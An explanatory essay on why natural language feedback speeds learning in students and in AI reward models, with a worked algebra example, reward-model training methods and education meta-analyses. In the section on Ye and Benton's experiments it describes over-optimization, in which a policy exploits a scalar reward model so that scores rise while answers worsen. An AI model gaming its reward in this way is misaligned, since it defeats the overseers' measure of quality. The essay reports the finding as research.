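# Why natural language feedback speeds learning in students and in reward models

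## Feedback to students and to reward models

Natural language feedback is a comment in ordinary words on an attempt at a task, such as a teacher's note "you forgot to change the sign here" rather than a mark of 6/10. Students often learn more from an explained correction or a fully worked solution than from a mark. Similarly, machine-learning researchers report that reward models, which are AI models trained to judge other models' answers, often need fewer training examples when each verdict comes with written reasons.

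There are four competing explanations for why natural language feedback speeds learning. The first is that words carry more information than a score. The second is that examples and comments save the learner from searching. The third is that learners benefit from the explaining they do for themselves. The fourth is that the gain comes from extra time, extra computing or a stronger teacher, and the words themselves matter little.

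### One mistake and four comments

Take a student who has to solve 3(x − 4) + 2 = x + 6 and hands in five lines:

1. 3x − 12 + 2 = x + 6
2. 3x − 10 = x + 6
3. 3x = x − 4
4. 2x = −4
5. x = −2

The mistake is in step three. To clear the −10 from the left, the student should have added 10 to both sides, which gives 3x = x + 16, but subtracted 10 from the right side instead. Steps four and five are done correctly but start from the wrong equation. The right answer is x = 8.

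If a teacher marks a five-line solution "wrong", the student doesn't know which line contains the error. "Step three is wrong" locates the error, but the student still has to correct it. If the teacher writes out the corrected step, 3x = x + 16, the student can redo the last two lines from there, but isn't told why the original step was wrong. The teacher can also give a full solution, with five correct lines ending in x = 8. This is the longest of the four comments, but it doesn't mark where the student went wrong, so the student has to compare the two solutions to find the error.

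In the matching case for a reward model, the model receives the same problem with two answers, the correct solution (A) and the one above (B). In the usual kind of training, the only feedback is the label "A beats B". In the richer kind, the model also receives reasons: B mishandles the −10 in step three, and A's answer checks out in the original equation. This differs a little from the classroom, where the student is learning algebra and gets comments on their own work. The reward model is learning to mark, so its own work is its verdict on the two answers, which other models usually wrote.

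### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

Much of what people want from an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, has no formula. Developers therefore collect human comparisons of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions to train another model, called the policy, which produces answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The comparisons are expensive, and Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that the reward model for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, required a million of them.

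Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A scalar reward model scores an answer with a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to an existing language model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, that layer computes the score from the model's internal representation of the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word).

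To get from scores to preferences, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, y+ for the preferred answer and y− for the rejected one. The model puts the probability that a judge prefers y+ at

σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a difference of zero comes out as one half. Training then minimises the loss

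−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)),

which is small when the model gives high probability to the choice people actually made.

Suppose that early in training the model scores the correct solution A at 0.4 and the faulty solution B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, so A's score rises relative to B's. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.37, and if A were ahead by 2, it would be 0.13. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference also shrinks, from 0.69 to 0.31 and then 0.12, so the model learns little more from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

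The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would give the same loss as 0.4 and 1.2. Step three doesn't appear in the formula, so if A is also longer or neater than B, the label fits those features just as well, and only other pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

The textbook describes outcome reward models, which learn from whether the final answer is correct, with that one label copied onto every token of the solution. In B, steps one and two are fine but train towards "incorrect" along with the rest. A process reward model gets finer labels, with each step marked correct, neutral or incorrect at its end, which is the nearest numerical equivalent of "step three is wrong". These labels usually concern the step itself, not whether the solution is still on course, so an annotator might well mark steps four and five as correct.

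### Reward models that write

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict or score. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, distinguishes those that rate one answer ("3 out of 5") from those that compare two. In the simplest version, a developer prompts an ordinary language model to act as judge, with no special training. A well-known prompt asks for a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, and warns against favouring the answer that comes first or is longer. The line between generative and scalar models is a bit blurred, because GenRM, a method the survey also covers, prompts a language model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward.

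Sources disagree on whether reward models judge better when they write before judging. According to the textbook, these generative models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model tests. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, say they are more accurate and robust. The starting model may explain part of the disagreement. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* team failed to build a generative reward model from the Llama model it had used for its scalar one, and succeeded only with a model already trained to reason before responding.

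Developers commonly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on the same preference pairs. The model writes several critiques of A and B, each ending in a verdict. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm makes attempts that score above average more likely. The label still shows only that A beats B, and in this basic set-up nobody checks the critique itself.

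### Where the words enter training

Natural language feedback can serve as extra input to a reward model. Ye and colleagues had language models write a short critique of each answer separately, appended each critique to its answer, and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. The loss stays the same except for a small margin term, which reflects how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. The reward model might now score answer B together with a note about a sign error in step three, instead of answer B alone. It also requires critiques at test time, and in the experiments the same language model wrote them for both the training and test pairs. A student in that position would take an exam with someone's comments already written next to their answers.

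Alternatively, the model can learn to imitate the feedback by predicting a reference critique word by word. *MM-RLHF* (2025) adds this to a reward model for systems that handle more than text. One part of the model learns to write critiques based on human annotations, another learns to turn a critique into a score, and the training loss is the sum of the two parts' losses. During training the scoring part receives the reference critiques, but in use it receives the model's own, which may be worse. *MuseCritic* (2026) addresses this mismatch in a reward model for songs, which first learns to imitate critiques by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and then learns to score from critiques it has written itself.

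Human critiques can also be used to score a reward model's own critiques. This is useful because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so a right verdict doesn't show that the critique behind it is sound. Wang and colleagues found that generative reward models reached the right verdict with a flawed critique at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. In one of their examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model called both answers factually correct and preferred A for its fuller structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors. Training on the verdict alone would reward the model's critique in full. Wang and colleagues therefore have another language model extract the main arguments from both critiques and measure the overlap. A right verdict earns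 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is high enough, and a wrong verdict earns nothing, regardless of the critique.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the standard into key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A helper model trained on human critiques lists these points, and a second helper marks each one as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the respective counts, the critique scores 2m/(2m + u + 2e). For the algebra pair, the points might be that A's answer satisfies the equation, that B fails at step three, and that the fault is a sign error. A critique that makes the first two points and omits the third scores 4/5. If it blames the bracket instead, it scores 4/6, because an incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. *EnGRICH* is the closest of these methods to a teacher handing back homework. When all of the model's attempts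 at a pair end in the wrong verdict, the model receives the key points and the marks for one failed attempt, then tries again without being told which answer people preferred.

Finally, developers can turn text into labels and then discard the text. *WildReward* (2026) uses an automated process to convert users' reactions to answers in real chatbot conversations into 186,000 training instances. The reward model learns from these by ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered grades, and needs no preference pairs. A user's remark that step three is wrong could similarly become a poor grade for the whole solution, or an "incorrect" label on that step. The step label keeps more of what the user wrote. Either way, the reward model never receives the user's words, so any gain comes from cheaper or more plentiful labels.

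### Worked examples, self-explanations and explained feedback

Research on students has its own terms for what a teacher can add to a mark. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) reviews over a hundred works and builds on a distinction between verification, which tells learners whether an answer is right, and elaboration, which gives them information they can use to improve it. For example, "wrong" is verification, "step three is wrong" is what Shute calls error flagging, and the corrected line is correct-response feedback confined to one step.

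Explained feedback also gives a reason, such as "add 10 to both sides, because that cancels the −10". None of the four comments on the algebra does this. Even the full solution shows how to proceed but not why. An experiment in *Supporting comprehension* tested the effect of adding an explanation. Students read a text and took a practice test on it. Some got no feedback, some learned whether they were right and what the correct answer was, and some got the same information plus sentences from the text explaining why that answer was correct. Any difference between the last two groups comes from the explanation or from the extra reading.

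A worked example is a problem shown with its full, step-by-step solution. Students typically study it before they try a similar problem. A self-explanation is an explanation that learners produce for themselves, for instance by working out why a line in an example follows from the line before. Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989), in *Self explanations*, recorded students thinking aloud while they studied worked examples in mechanics, and compared the explanations of good and poor students. They also discussed how well the AI models of their day accounted for such findings, so comparisons between students and machines predate reward models for chatbots.

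Worked examples and self-explanation are not feedback in the strict sense. *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) calls feedback a "consequence" of performance, which comes after the student has responded to some initial teaching. A worked example can arrive before any attempt, and a self-explanation needs no outside comment. Still, their mechanisms are the natural ones to compare. Hattie and Timperley describe a continuum along which feedback turns into new instruction as it grows more elaborate, and Shute lists worked examples among the forms of elaboration. The full solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = x + 6 has the same content whether it arrives before or after the student's attempt. And a student who hears only that step three is wrong has to explain the error to themselves, or they learn only where it is.

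The methods for reward models also mix feedback with other ways of learning. A reference critique that the model imitates is more like a worked example of marking than a comment on the model's own marking. Writing reasons before a verdict, as a generative reward model does, at least looks like self-explanation.

### Two measures of learning faster

Machine-learning researchers usually express the gain as sample efficiency, meaning how few training examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. To compare two methods, they divide the number of examples one method needs to reach that level by the number the other needs. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with critiques from the language model Command R+ was about as accurate as one trained on 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, a model trained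 on 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. That ratio of more than 40 fits the paper's claim that one pair with a good critique can be worth 40 ordinary ones.

Such a ratio applies to only one point on the learning curve. With Command R+ critiques for all the training data, the advantage faded as the number of examples grew, and at around 200,000 the two kinds of model performed about equally. The ratio also omits the effort of producing the critiques, since it counts a pair with two paragraphs of commentary as one example, the same as a pair with none.

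Education researchers mostly report an effect size, d or g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The two measures differ by a correction for small samples. If students with comments average 74 points, students with only marks average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, d is 0.4. Hattie and Timperley give an average of 0.79 across 12 meta-analyses of feedback, compared with 0.40 for a typical influence on achievement. In the meta-analysis they consider the most systematic, by Kluger and DeNisi, the average was 0.38 and 32% of the effects were negative. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 places the average student who got feedback at about the 65th percentile of those who did not.

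Converting between sample efficiency and effect size requires further data. On a graph of performance against amount of training, sample efficiency is the horizontal distance between two curves and effect size is the vertical distance, so the relationship between them depends on the slope. In Ye and colleagues' study, critiques reduced the data needed by a factor of 18 but raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points at 5,000 pairs. On a steeper curve, the same 6-point gain would have meant a much smaller reduction in data. Most education studies test students after a fixed amount of teaching, so they have no curve from which to calculate a sample-efficiency ratio.

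The standard deviation also makes students and reward models hard to compare. In a classroom, it measures how much students differ from one another. A reward-model experiment often trains only one model per condition, so there is no standard deviation to divide by. Researchers could repeat the training with different random seeds, but runs of the same model on the same data may differ very little, and dividing by such a small standard deviation would make a modest gain look far larger than gains in education. We therefore cannot tell from a d of 0.79 for students and a factor of 18 for reward models which of them gains more.

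## The view that words carry more information than a score

People who hold this view treat learning as a process of elimination. A learner starts with many possible ideas of what makes an answer good, and feedback rules some of them out. A comment rules out more wrong ideas than a score does, so the learner needs fewer attempts. A comment can also identify the feature that made the answer good or bad, which the learner would have to guess from a score alone.

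*STRIDE* (2026), which trains language models with comments on each step of their reasoning, describes a numerical reward as a many-to-one mapping. The reward reduces a solution with many parts to a single number, so solutions with different errors can get the same reward. Similarly, two students can both get 6/10 on an algebra problem, one for a sign error and the other for expanding a bracket wrongly, and neither can tell from the mark what to fix.

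*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) adds that a model that rarely succeeds rarely earns a reward, so it learns very little from most of its attempts. Even its successes tend to change its internal representations in only a few directions. Training the model on the feedback text as well can add some of the missing directions.

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. A written comment can carry hundreds of bits, but many of them concern only the choice of words. On this view, the comment's usefulness depends on how many wrong ideas it rules out.

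### What a preference label leaves open

If the correct algebra solution is also the longer one, the label doesn't show whether the judge preferred it for its correctness or its length, so the reward model needs other pairs to separate the two. How many it needs depends on how the features vary. Suppose the judge cares about exactly one feature out of 1,000 candidates. If the features vary independently, each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after ten labels only about one is left. A single comment that names the feature therefore gives the reward model about as much information as ten labels.

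Labels carry less information when features are correlated. If the correct answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs, only one pair in 20 can distinguish a judge who wants correctness from one who wants length. Until the reward model sees such a pair, a preference for length predicts the labels perfectly. Its accuracy on similar pairs won't reveal the problem. In the French Revolution example from Wang and colleagues, the critique had this fault because it reached the human's verdict for a reason the human didn't share.

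### Preferences with the reasons attached

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested the effect of having people give reasons along with the label. Their main task is to learn which mushrooms a forager prefers. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each, and its score is a weighted sum of the features. A comparison alone shows that one mushroom is better, but not whether the reason is its colour or its smell.

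In addition to the usual comparison of whole mushrooms, the researchers asked people which mushroom was better on each feature, and trained the reward model on these answers with the same kind of loss. They also asked people to describe which features mattered, and treated every feature a person left out as irrelevant to that choice.

Assuming that the features a person doesn't mention didn't affect their choice produces extra training data. If someone prefers a light, pleasant-smelling mushroom to a heavy, stinky one and mentions only the smell, they should also prefer a heavy, pleasant-smelling mushroom to a light, stinky one. Researchers can therefore swap the mushrooms' weights and keep the label. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the person names one, the other five can be swapped in 2^5 − 1 = 31 ways, so one comparison with a short reason becomes 32 comparisons.

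With simulated users, the two additions together produced an accurate reward model from the fewest comparisons, and comparisons alone did worst. Each addition also helped on its own. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered, as the elimination view predicts, because naming that feature rules out the other five. When all six matter, an honest description leaves none out, so there is nothing to swap.

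The method also beat bare comparisons on a flight-booking task, where real people had written descriptions of their preferences, such as liking certain airlines and disliking long stops. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turned each description into a list of relevant features. In a further study, 36 people labelled mushrooms, 12 with each kind of question, and the results matched the simulations. However, the researchers gave the participants scoring rules and trained them to calculate which mushroom was tastier, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes.

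The labellers' time matters too, since a comment that takes as long as ten labels saves no time. People who gave descriptions as well as comparisons did not take significantly longer than those who gave only comparisons. People who compared every feature without giving descriptions did take longer. However, with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

This is harder to apply to reward models for text. Peng and colleagues assume that a score is a sum of separate features, and that software can swap one feature without changing the others. They point out that swapping the toxicity of two written answers would be difficult. It can also be wrong to infer that a feature is irrelevant because a person didn't mention it, since people forget things. The researchers therefore swapped only values that appeared in the pair itself, and didn't assume that an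 unmentioned feature never matters.

### A formal account of learning from comments

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, extend the idea to feedback in any words. In their set-up, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as proposing a solution, and receives a comment on it. Each action has a reward, but the learner never sees the reward and must find good actions from the comments alone.

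A hypothesis is a description of the problem complete enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback each action would receive. For film recommendations, a hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films from the 21st century. The learner starts with a large set of hypotheses, one of which is true.

To use a comment, the learner needs a verifier that checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with it. The verifier returns 0 if so and a penalty of up to 1 if not. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test in programming, because passing shows only that nothing so far has contradicted the hypothesis, not that it is true. In their example, a coin lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and gets the feedback "match". This rules out 0, since that coin never lands heads, but leaves 0.1 and 0.5. "Match" carries no more information than a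 reward of 1 would. If the feedback were that the guess missed and the coin seems to favour tails, a suitable verifier could also penalise 0.5.

The transfer eluder dimension measures how quickly comments reveal the rewards of actions. It is defined using a list of actions, built one at a time, along with the comments each action receives. An action can be added only if two hypotheses that both fit the earlier comments still disagree noticeably about its reward. The dimension is the length of the longest possible list. If it is small, a few comments are enough to predict the reward of every action. "Transfer" refers to the step from comments to rewards, which the older eluder dimension lacks because its hypotheses must fit earlier rewards instead of comments.

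Xu and colleagues then design an algorithm, HELiX, that discards hypotheses that comments contradict. They prove an upper limit on its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. This limit grows with the square root of the dimension.

### Ten options and five steps

The main example closely matches the four comments on the algebra problem. A solution has L steps, each with S options, and only one sequence of steps is right. With 10 options and 5 steps, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible solutions. Suppose the learner's first attempt goes wrong at step three.

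| Feedback on the attempt | Solutions still possible | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 99,999 | S^L | 100,000 |
| "The first error is in step three" | 900 | S × L | 50 |
| The corrected step three | 100 | L | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | constant | constant |

The verdict "wrong" rules out only the solution that the learner tried. Saying that the first error is in step three also confirms steps one and two. That leaves nine options for step three and ten for each of the last two steps, or 900 possible solutions. A correction to step three leaves only the last two steps to work out.

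The last two columns give orders of complexity, not numbers of attempts. They show how difficulty grows as problems get longer or have more options, and omit constants. For instance, a learner who hears where the first error is needs at most 46 attempts, with up to nine failures on each of the five steps and then the right solution. A learner who gets corrections needs at most six. A learner who hears only "right" or "wrong" could need all 100,000 attempts, and would need about 50,000 on average.

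The gap is so large because almost every attempt fails, so a mark of "wrong" carries little information. A student who gets half of their problems right learns a full bit from each mark. An untrained reward model guesses the right answer in half of its pairs, so a preference label can also carry close to a full bit. The earlier estimate of ten labels per comment is therefore a better guide to preference learning than the factor of 2,000 between the first two rows.

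The example also covers only one problem, which the learner tries repeatedly. By this measure, a full solution is the best feedback because the learner can copy it. But teachers usually want students to solve the next problem, and a reward model has to judge answers it hasn't seen. The measure leaves out the value of explaining why a step is right, though the explanation may be what helps in new cases.

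### When comments are no harder to learn from than rewards

Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result. They call feedback discriminative if the verifier can use it to tell two hypotheses apart at least as well as the difference in their rewards would allow, up to a constant factor. With such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension is never larger than the eluder dimension for learning from the reward itself. A comment like "wrong, because of the sign in step three" contains the verdict, so a learner who can read it is no worse off than one who gets only the score, and also learns where the error is.

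Xu and colleagues' theorem compares comments with rewards, whereas reward models usually start from preference labels. They list preference comparisons as feedback that is not discriminative, because "A beats B" is true whether both answers are good, both are bad or only B is bad. It seems safe to assume that a label with accurate reasons is at least as informative as the label alone, but the theorem doesn't establish how much the reasons add.

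The account relies on three assumptions. The learner must be able to work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn. It must also have a verifier that scores how well a hypothesis fits the feedback. Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning the true hypothesis fits it at least as well on average as any other. Misreadings that cancel out are therefore harmless, but systematic ones weaken the guarantee. In practice, a language model has to read the feedback and score the hypotheses, and according to the paper, some models may not be able to do this.

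The paper also acknowledges that its measure is not a lower bound, so a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback always names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the other actions, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner can solve the problem after one comment by following the advice. HELiX handles this case by stopping exploration once all the remaining hypotheses agree on the best action.

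In the paper's experiments with the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more reward than the same model did when it formed one hypothesis and acted on it. Both versions received the same feedback, so the experiments compare ways of using comments and don't measure how much information comments add beyond a score.

### Contradicting a guess and naming the requirement

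In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) distinguish between contradicting a guess and stating the real requirement, and a comment can do both. If a program guesses that a user wants a film from the 1980s, the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" shows that the guess is wrong and gives the right decade. A program that uses only the contradiction has to keep guessing.

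Suppose there are H candidate requirements, K of which are real. If the program learns only that a guess is wrong, the proven upper limit on the number of guesses it has to test grows roughly in proportion to H. If comments name the requirements, the limit doesn't depend on H. It grows with K/p, where p is the chance that the program extracts a missing requirement from an informative comment.

One test of this view used a version of Mastermind, a game in which the player must find a hidden code of colours. With three positions and 20 colours, there are 60 candidates, one for each colour in each position. The program tested 50.8 of them on average when it used only contradictions and 18.1 when the feedback named requirements. Its success rate rose from 74% to 99%. With three colours and nine candidates, the averages were 9.1 and 3.9. According to the proof, the number of tests should not grow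 with the number of candidates when feedback names requirements, so the rise from 3.9 to 18.1 shows that naming helped less than in the ideal case.

Feedback that names a requirement can also name the wrong one. In a film-recommendation task, the researchers replaced half of the named requirements with false ones. A program that immediately accepted every named requirement succeeded in 8% of runs. A program that tested each one before relying on it succeeded in 60%, compared with 90% when the requirements were unaltered.

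The same experiments give a reason to doubt that more words always help. Li and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the feedback in three forms: the original text, a yes-or-no signal derived from it, and the named requirement in a fixed format. With the simplest prompting method, the model succeeded on the film task in 17%, 27% and 40% of runs respectively. It did worst with the original text, even though that text contained everything in the other two forms. In a game of 20 Questions, one prompting method did much better with the text than with the yes-or-no signal (73% against 19%), but two others did worse with the text. The elimination view should therefore count only the information that the learner manages to extract.

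### How many labels one comment replaces

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the number of labels with the number of comments. Its program tunes a system's settings, such as the thickness of car body parts, to suit a decision maker whose preferences it has to learn. After each round of trials, the decision maker comments on the results. A language model uses all the comments so far to label pairs of results (up to 64 per round in the main experiments), and a statistical model learns from those labels which settings to try next.

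Averaged over ten test problems, one comment per round could match or beat 8 to 16 comparisons or scores per round. The comparisons and scores were free of error, unlike real people's. The advantage was greatest in the first rounds, and the programs that learned from comparisons or scores later caught up.

Part of the advantage comes from the comments describing the preference rule as a whole, for example that one measurement matters more than another, while each comparison concerned only two results. Another language model acted as the decision maker and was given the true rule in words. The program also asked it about its general goals before the first round. A real decision maker might not know their own preferences so precisely, and Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest testing the method with people.

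The shrinking advantage fits the elimination view, because if comments and examples supply the same knowledge, enough examples should make the comments redundant. Fading gains are weak evidence for the view, however, since almost any early advantage would fade as data accumulate. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues found that the benefit of critiques from Command R+ had also faded by about 200,000 preference pairs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related reversal for feedback without words. A demonstration of good behaviour narrows down the possible reward functions more than a comparison does when examples are few, but comparisons narrow them down further when examples are unlimited, because together they can rank all the possible behaviours.

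### Reward models trained on an expert's comments

Ye and Benton (2026) tested the view on reward models in full training runs in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a separate study from the one by Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues. They asked how to train a policy when an expert can judge its answers well but has time for only a few. They trained a reward model on the expert's comments and let it judge the rest.

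In one setting, the policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, it was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research. A stronger model took the place of the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of an answer and then scored the answer out of 100. Each reward model was built from the same model as its policy.

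In each round, the researchers trained the policy against the reward model, had the expert judge a fresh batch of the policy's answers, and then updated the reward model. The updates guard against over-optimization, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse by the expert's standard.

Ye and Benton measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. Training it took on the order of 100,000 judged answers and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Their metric, the performance gap recovered, is the share of this improvement that another method achieves with fewer judged answers. For example, a method that raised the story score by 31 points would recover about 80%.

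| How the reward model used the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, beyond the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Guidance in its prompt, based on the expert's judgments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
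| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Guidance in the prompt helped the reward model with the stories, but it did just as well without guidance on the plans. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, worked in both settings. However, fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the story reward model agree less with the expert than before. The researchers recommend a large first batch, and the smallest first batch in their story experiments had 3,000 critiques.

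The savings in the table are relative to an expert who judges every answer. Any usable reward model, even one trained only on scores, would need fewer expert judgments than that, so the savings don't measure the value of words. Two further experiments with the stories test that value more directly.

Ye and Benton tested whether the expert's scores add anything to the comments. They showed the reward model a story with the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment and score, and discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique. They then fine-tuned the reward model on the rest. It recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not it had also seen the expert's score. This is what the elimination view predicts, since a detailed critique already makes clear roughly how good the story is.

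In the other experiment, they removed the comments and kept the scores. They trained a scalar reward model to predict the expert's score, using as many expert samples as the larger batches in the table. The policy over-optimized against this model within 200 steps in every round. Each update brought the model back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. With reward models that had learned from full critiques, the policy could train for 500 to 800 steps between updates.

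The scalar model in this comparison lacks both the expert's comments and the chance to reason in writing before it gives a score, and either difference could explain why it was easier to exploit. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the reward model with no expert training also wrote out its reasoning and recovered only 8% of the gap. But the comments may help only a model that can reason with them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a reward model that reasons before scoring and trains only on the expert's scores.

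The evidence is also thin in other ways. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, although they report that the differences between methods were larger than those between runs. They studied two tasks and used an AI expert as a simplified stand-in for a human one. A human might write shorter and less consistent comments than Claude Opus, and how much the gain depends on the critic is a separate question.

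### Students and the amount of information in feedback

The main evidence for students is a meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), based on the individual studies behind Hattie's earlier summaries of feedback research. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.55, or 0.48 after 35 extreme values were removed, and 17% of the effects were negative. Hattie and Timperley had earlier reported an average of 0.79. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie attribute the difference mainly to leaving out studies that had incomplete data or little to do with learning in education.

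They then sorted effects by how much information the feedback contained. Rewards and punishments, which contain the least, had an average effect of 0.24 across 39 effects. Corrective feedback, which typically tells students whether they were right and what the correct answer is, averaged 0.46 across 238 effects. What they call high-information feedback averaged 0.99 across 42 effects. The confidence intervals for the last two groups are far apart, at 0.39 to 0.55 and 0.82 to 1.15. They conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains.

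The ranking fits the elimination view, but the groups don't match the view's central comparison between a verdict and a comment. The corrective group includes both bare right-or-wrong marks and the correct answer. The lowest group consists of rewards, such as gold stars, and punishments, which aim to change how often students do something rather than to give a less detailed correction.

High-information feedback differs in kind as well as amount. The coding rules required it to include everything in corrective feedback plus information on self-regulation, meaning how students monitor their attention, emotions or motivation while they work. In the discussion, Wisniewski and colleagues describe it more loosely, as feedback that helps students understand what mistakes they made, why, and how to avoid them, and that only sometimes covers self-regulation. An explanation of the sign error in step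 three fits the looser description but not the coding rules. The effect of 0.99 could therefore come partly from advice on how to study, which helps for reasons that have little to do with ruling out wrong answers.

The three averages come from different studies, with different subjects, ages and tests, rather than from comparisons of students within the same experiment, and the results vary widely within each group. The researchers sorted only about a third of the effects by type, and did so from the articles' abstracts. Studies that only compared students before and after feedback averaged 0.63, while those with a control group averaged 0.42, probably because students also improve for other reasons. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, and only the journal articles showed the lopsided spread of results that can arise when small or negative effects go unpublished. The researchers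 examined each of these features separately, so part of the higher average for high-information feedback could come from weaker designs or selective publication in that group. A fairer test would give students on the same task either a mark or a mark with an explanation, then compare their results on new problems.

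## The view that examples and comments save the learner from searching

A learner without help has to spend time and attention finding a good solution before learning from it. On the search view, examples and comments speed learning mainly by shortening this search. This view differs from the elimination view, which is about how much information a comment contains rather than how much work it saves the learner.

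### How searching gets in the way of learning

The best-known version of this view about students is cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on that store.

Suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates steadily and covers 90 metres in 6 seconds. How fast is it going at the end? A novice tends to work backwards from the goal. Final speed is acceleration times time, but the acceleration is unknown, so finding it becomes a new goal. The novice looks for a formula that contains acceleration, tries distance = ½ × acceleration × time², gets 5 metres per second squared, and uses that to get a final speed of 30 metres per second. Meanwhile, they have to keep track of both goals, the known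 quantities and the formulas they have tried. That leaves little attention for noticing the pattern of the solution, which would help with the next problem.

Psychologists call such a pattern a schema. It lets a person recognise a type of problem and recall the method that goes with it. Someone with the right schema works forwards from the given quantities and hardly searches. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes how Sweller's group came to doubt the view, held by many educators in the 1980s, that students acquired schemas best by solving lots of problems. Students who practised in the traditional way often fell back on trial and error, while those who first studied worked examples tended to use more efficient strategies and seemed to attend to the structure of the problems.

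A worked example shows the solution, so the student does not have to search for it and can concentrate on how each step follows from the last. A comment that corrects a faulty step removes part of the search, because the student no longer has to look for the error.

Cognitive load theory also predicts that two examples with the same information will teach differently if one is harder to take in. Tarmizi and Sweller tested this in 1988 with circle geometry, in experiments that Atkinson and colleagues review. When the explanations were separate from the diagram and students had to match the two, worked examples gave no advantage, and students who had only solved problems were faster on the later test. When the researchers wrote the explanations into the diagram, the examples worked better than ordinary practice. Students probably did extract less from the separated layout, as a supporter of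 the elimination view could reply, but cognitive load theory explains why.

### Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments

The classic evidence comes from five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985). The first tested whether skill in algebra depends on schemas by comparing Year 9 students, Year 11 students and university mathematics students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at distinguishing equations that look alike but need different methods, as one would expect if they had learned to see equations as familiar types.

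The other four experiments tested worked examples. One group got pairs of similar problems with the first of each pair already solved, while the other group solved both. Studying an example took considerably less time than solving the same problem, and the students who studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper (2024), the fifth experiment controlled for study time, and the students who had studied examples still took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

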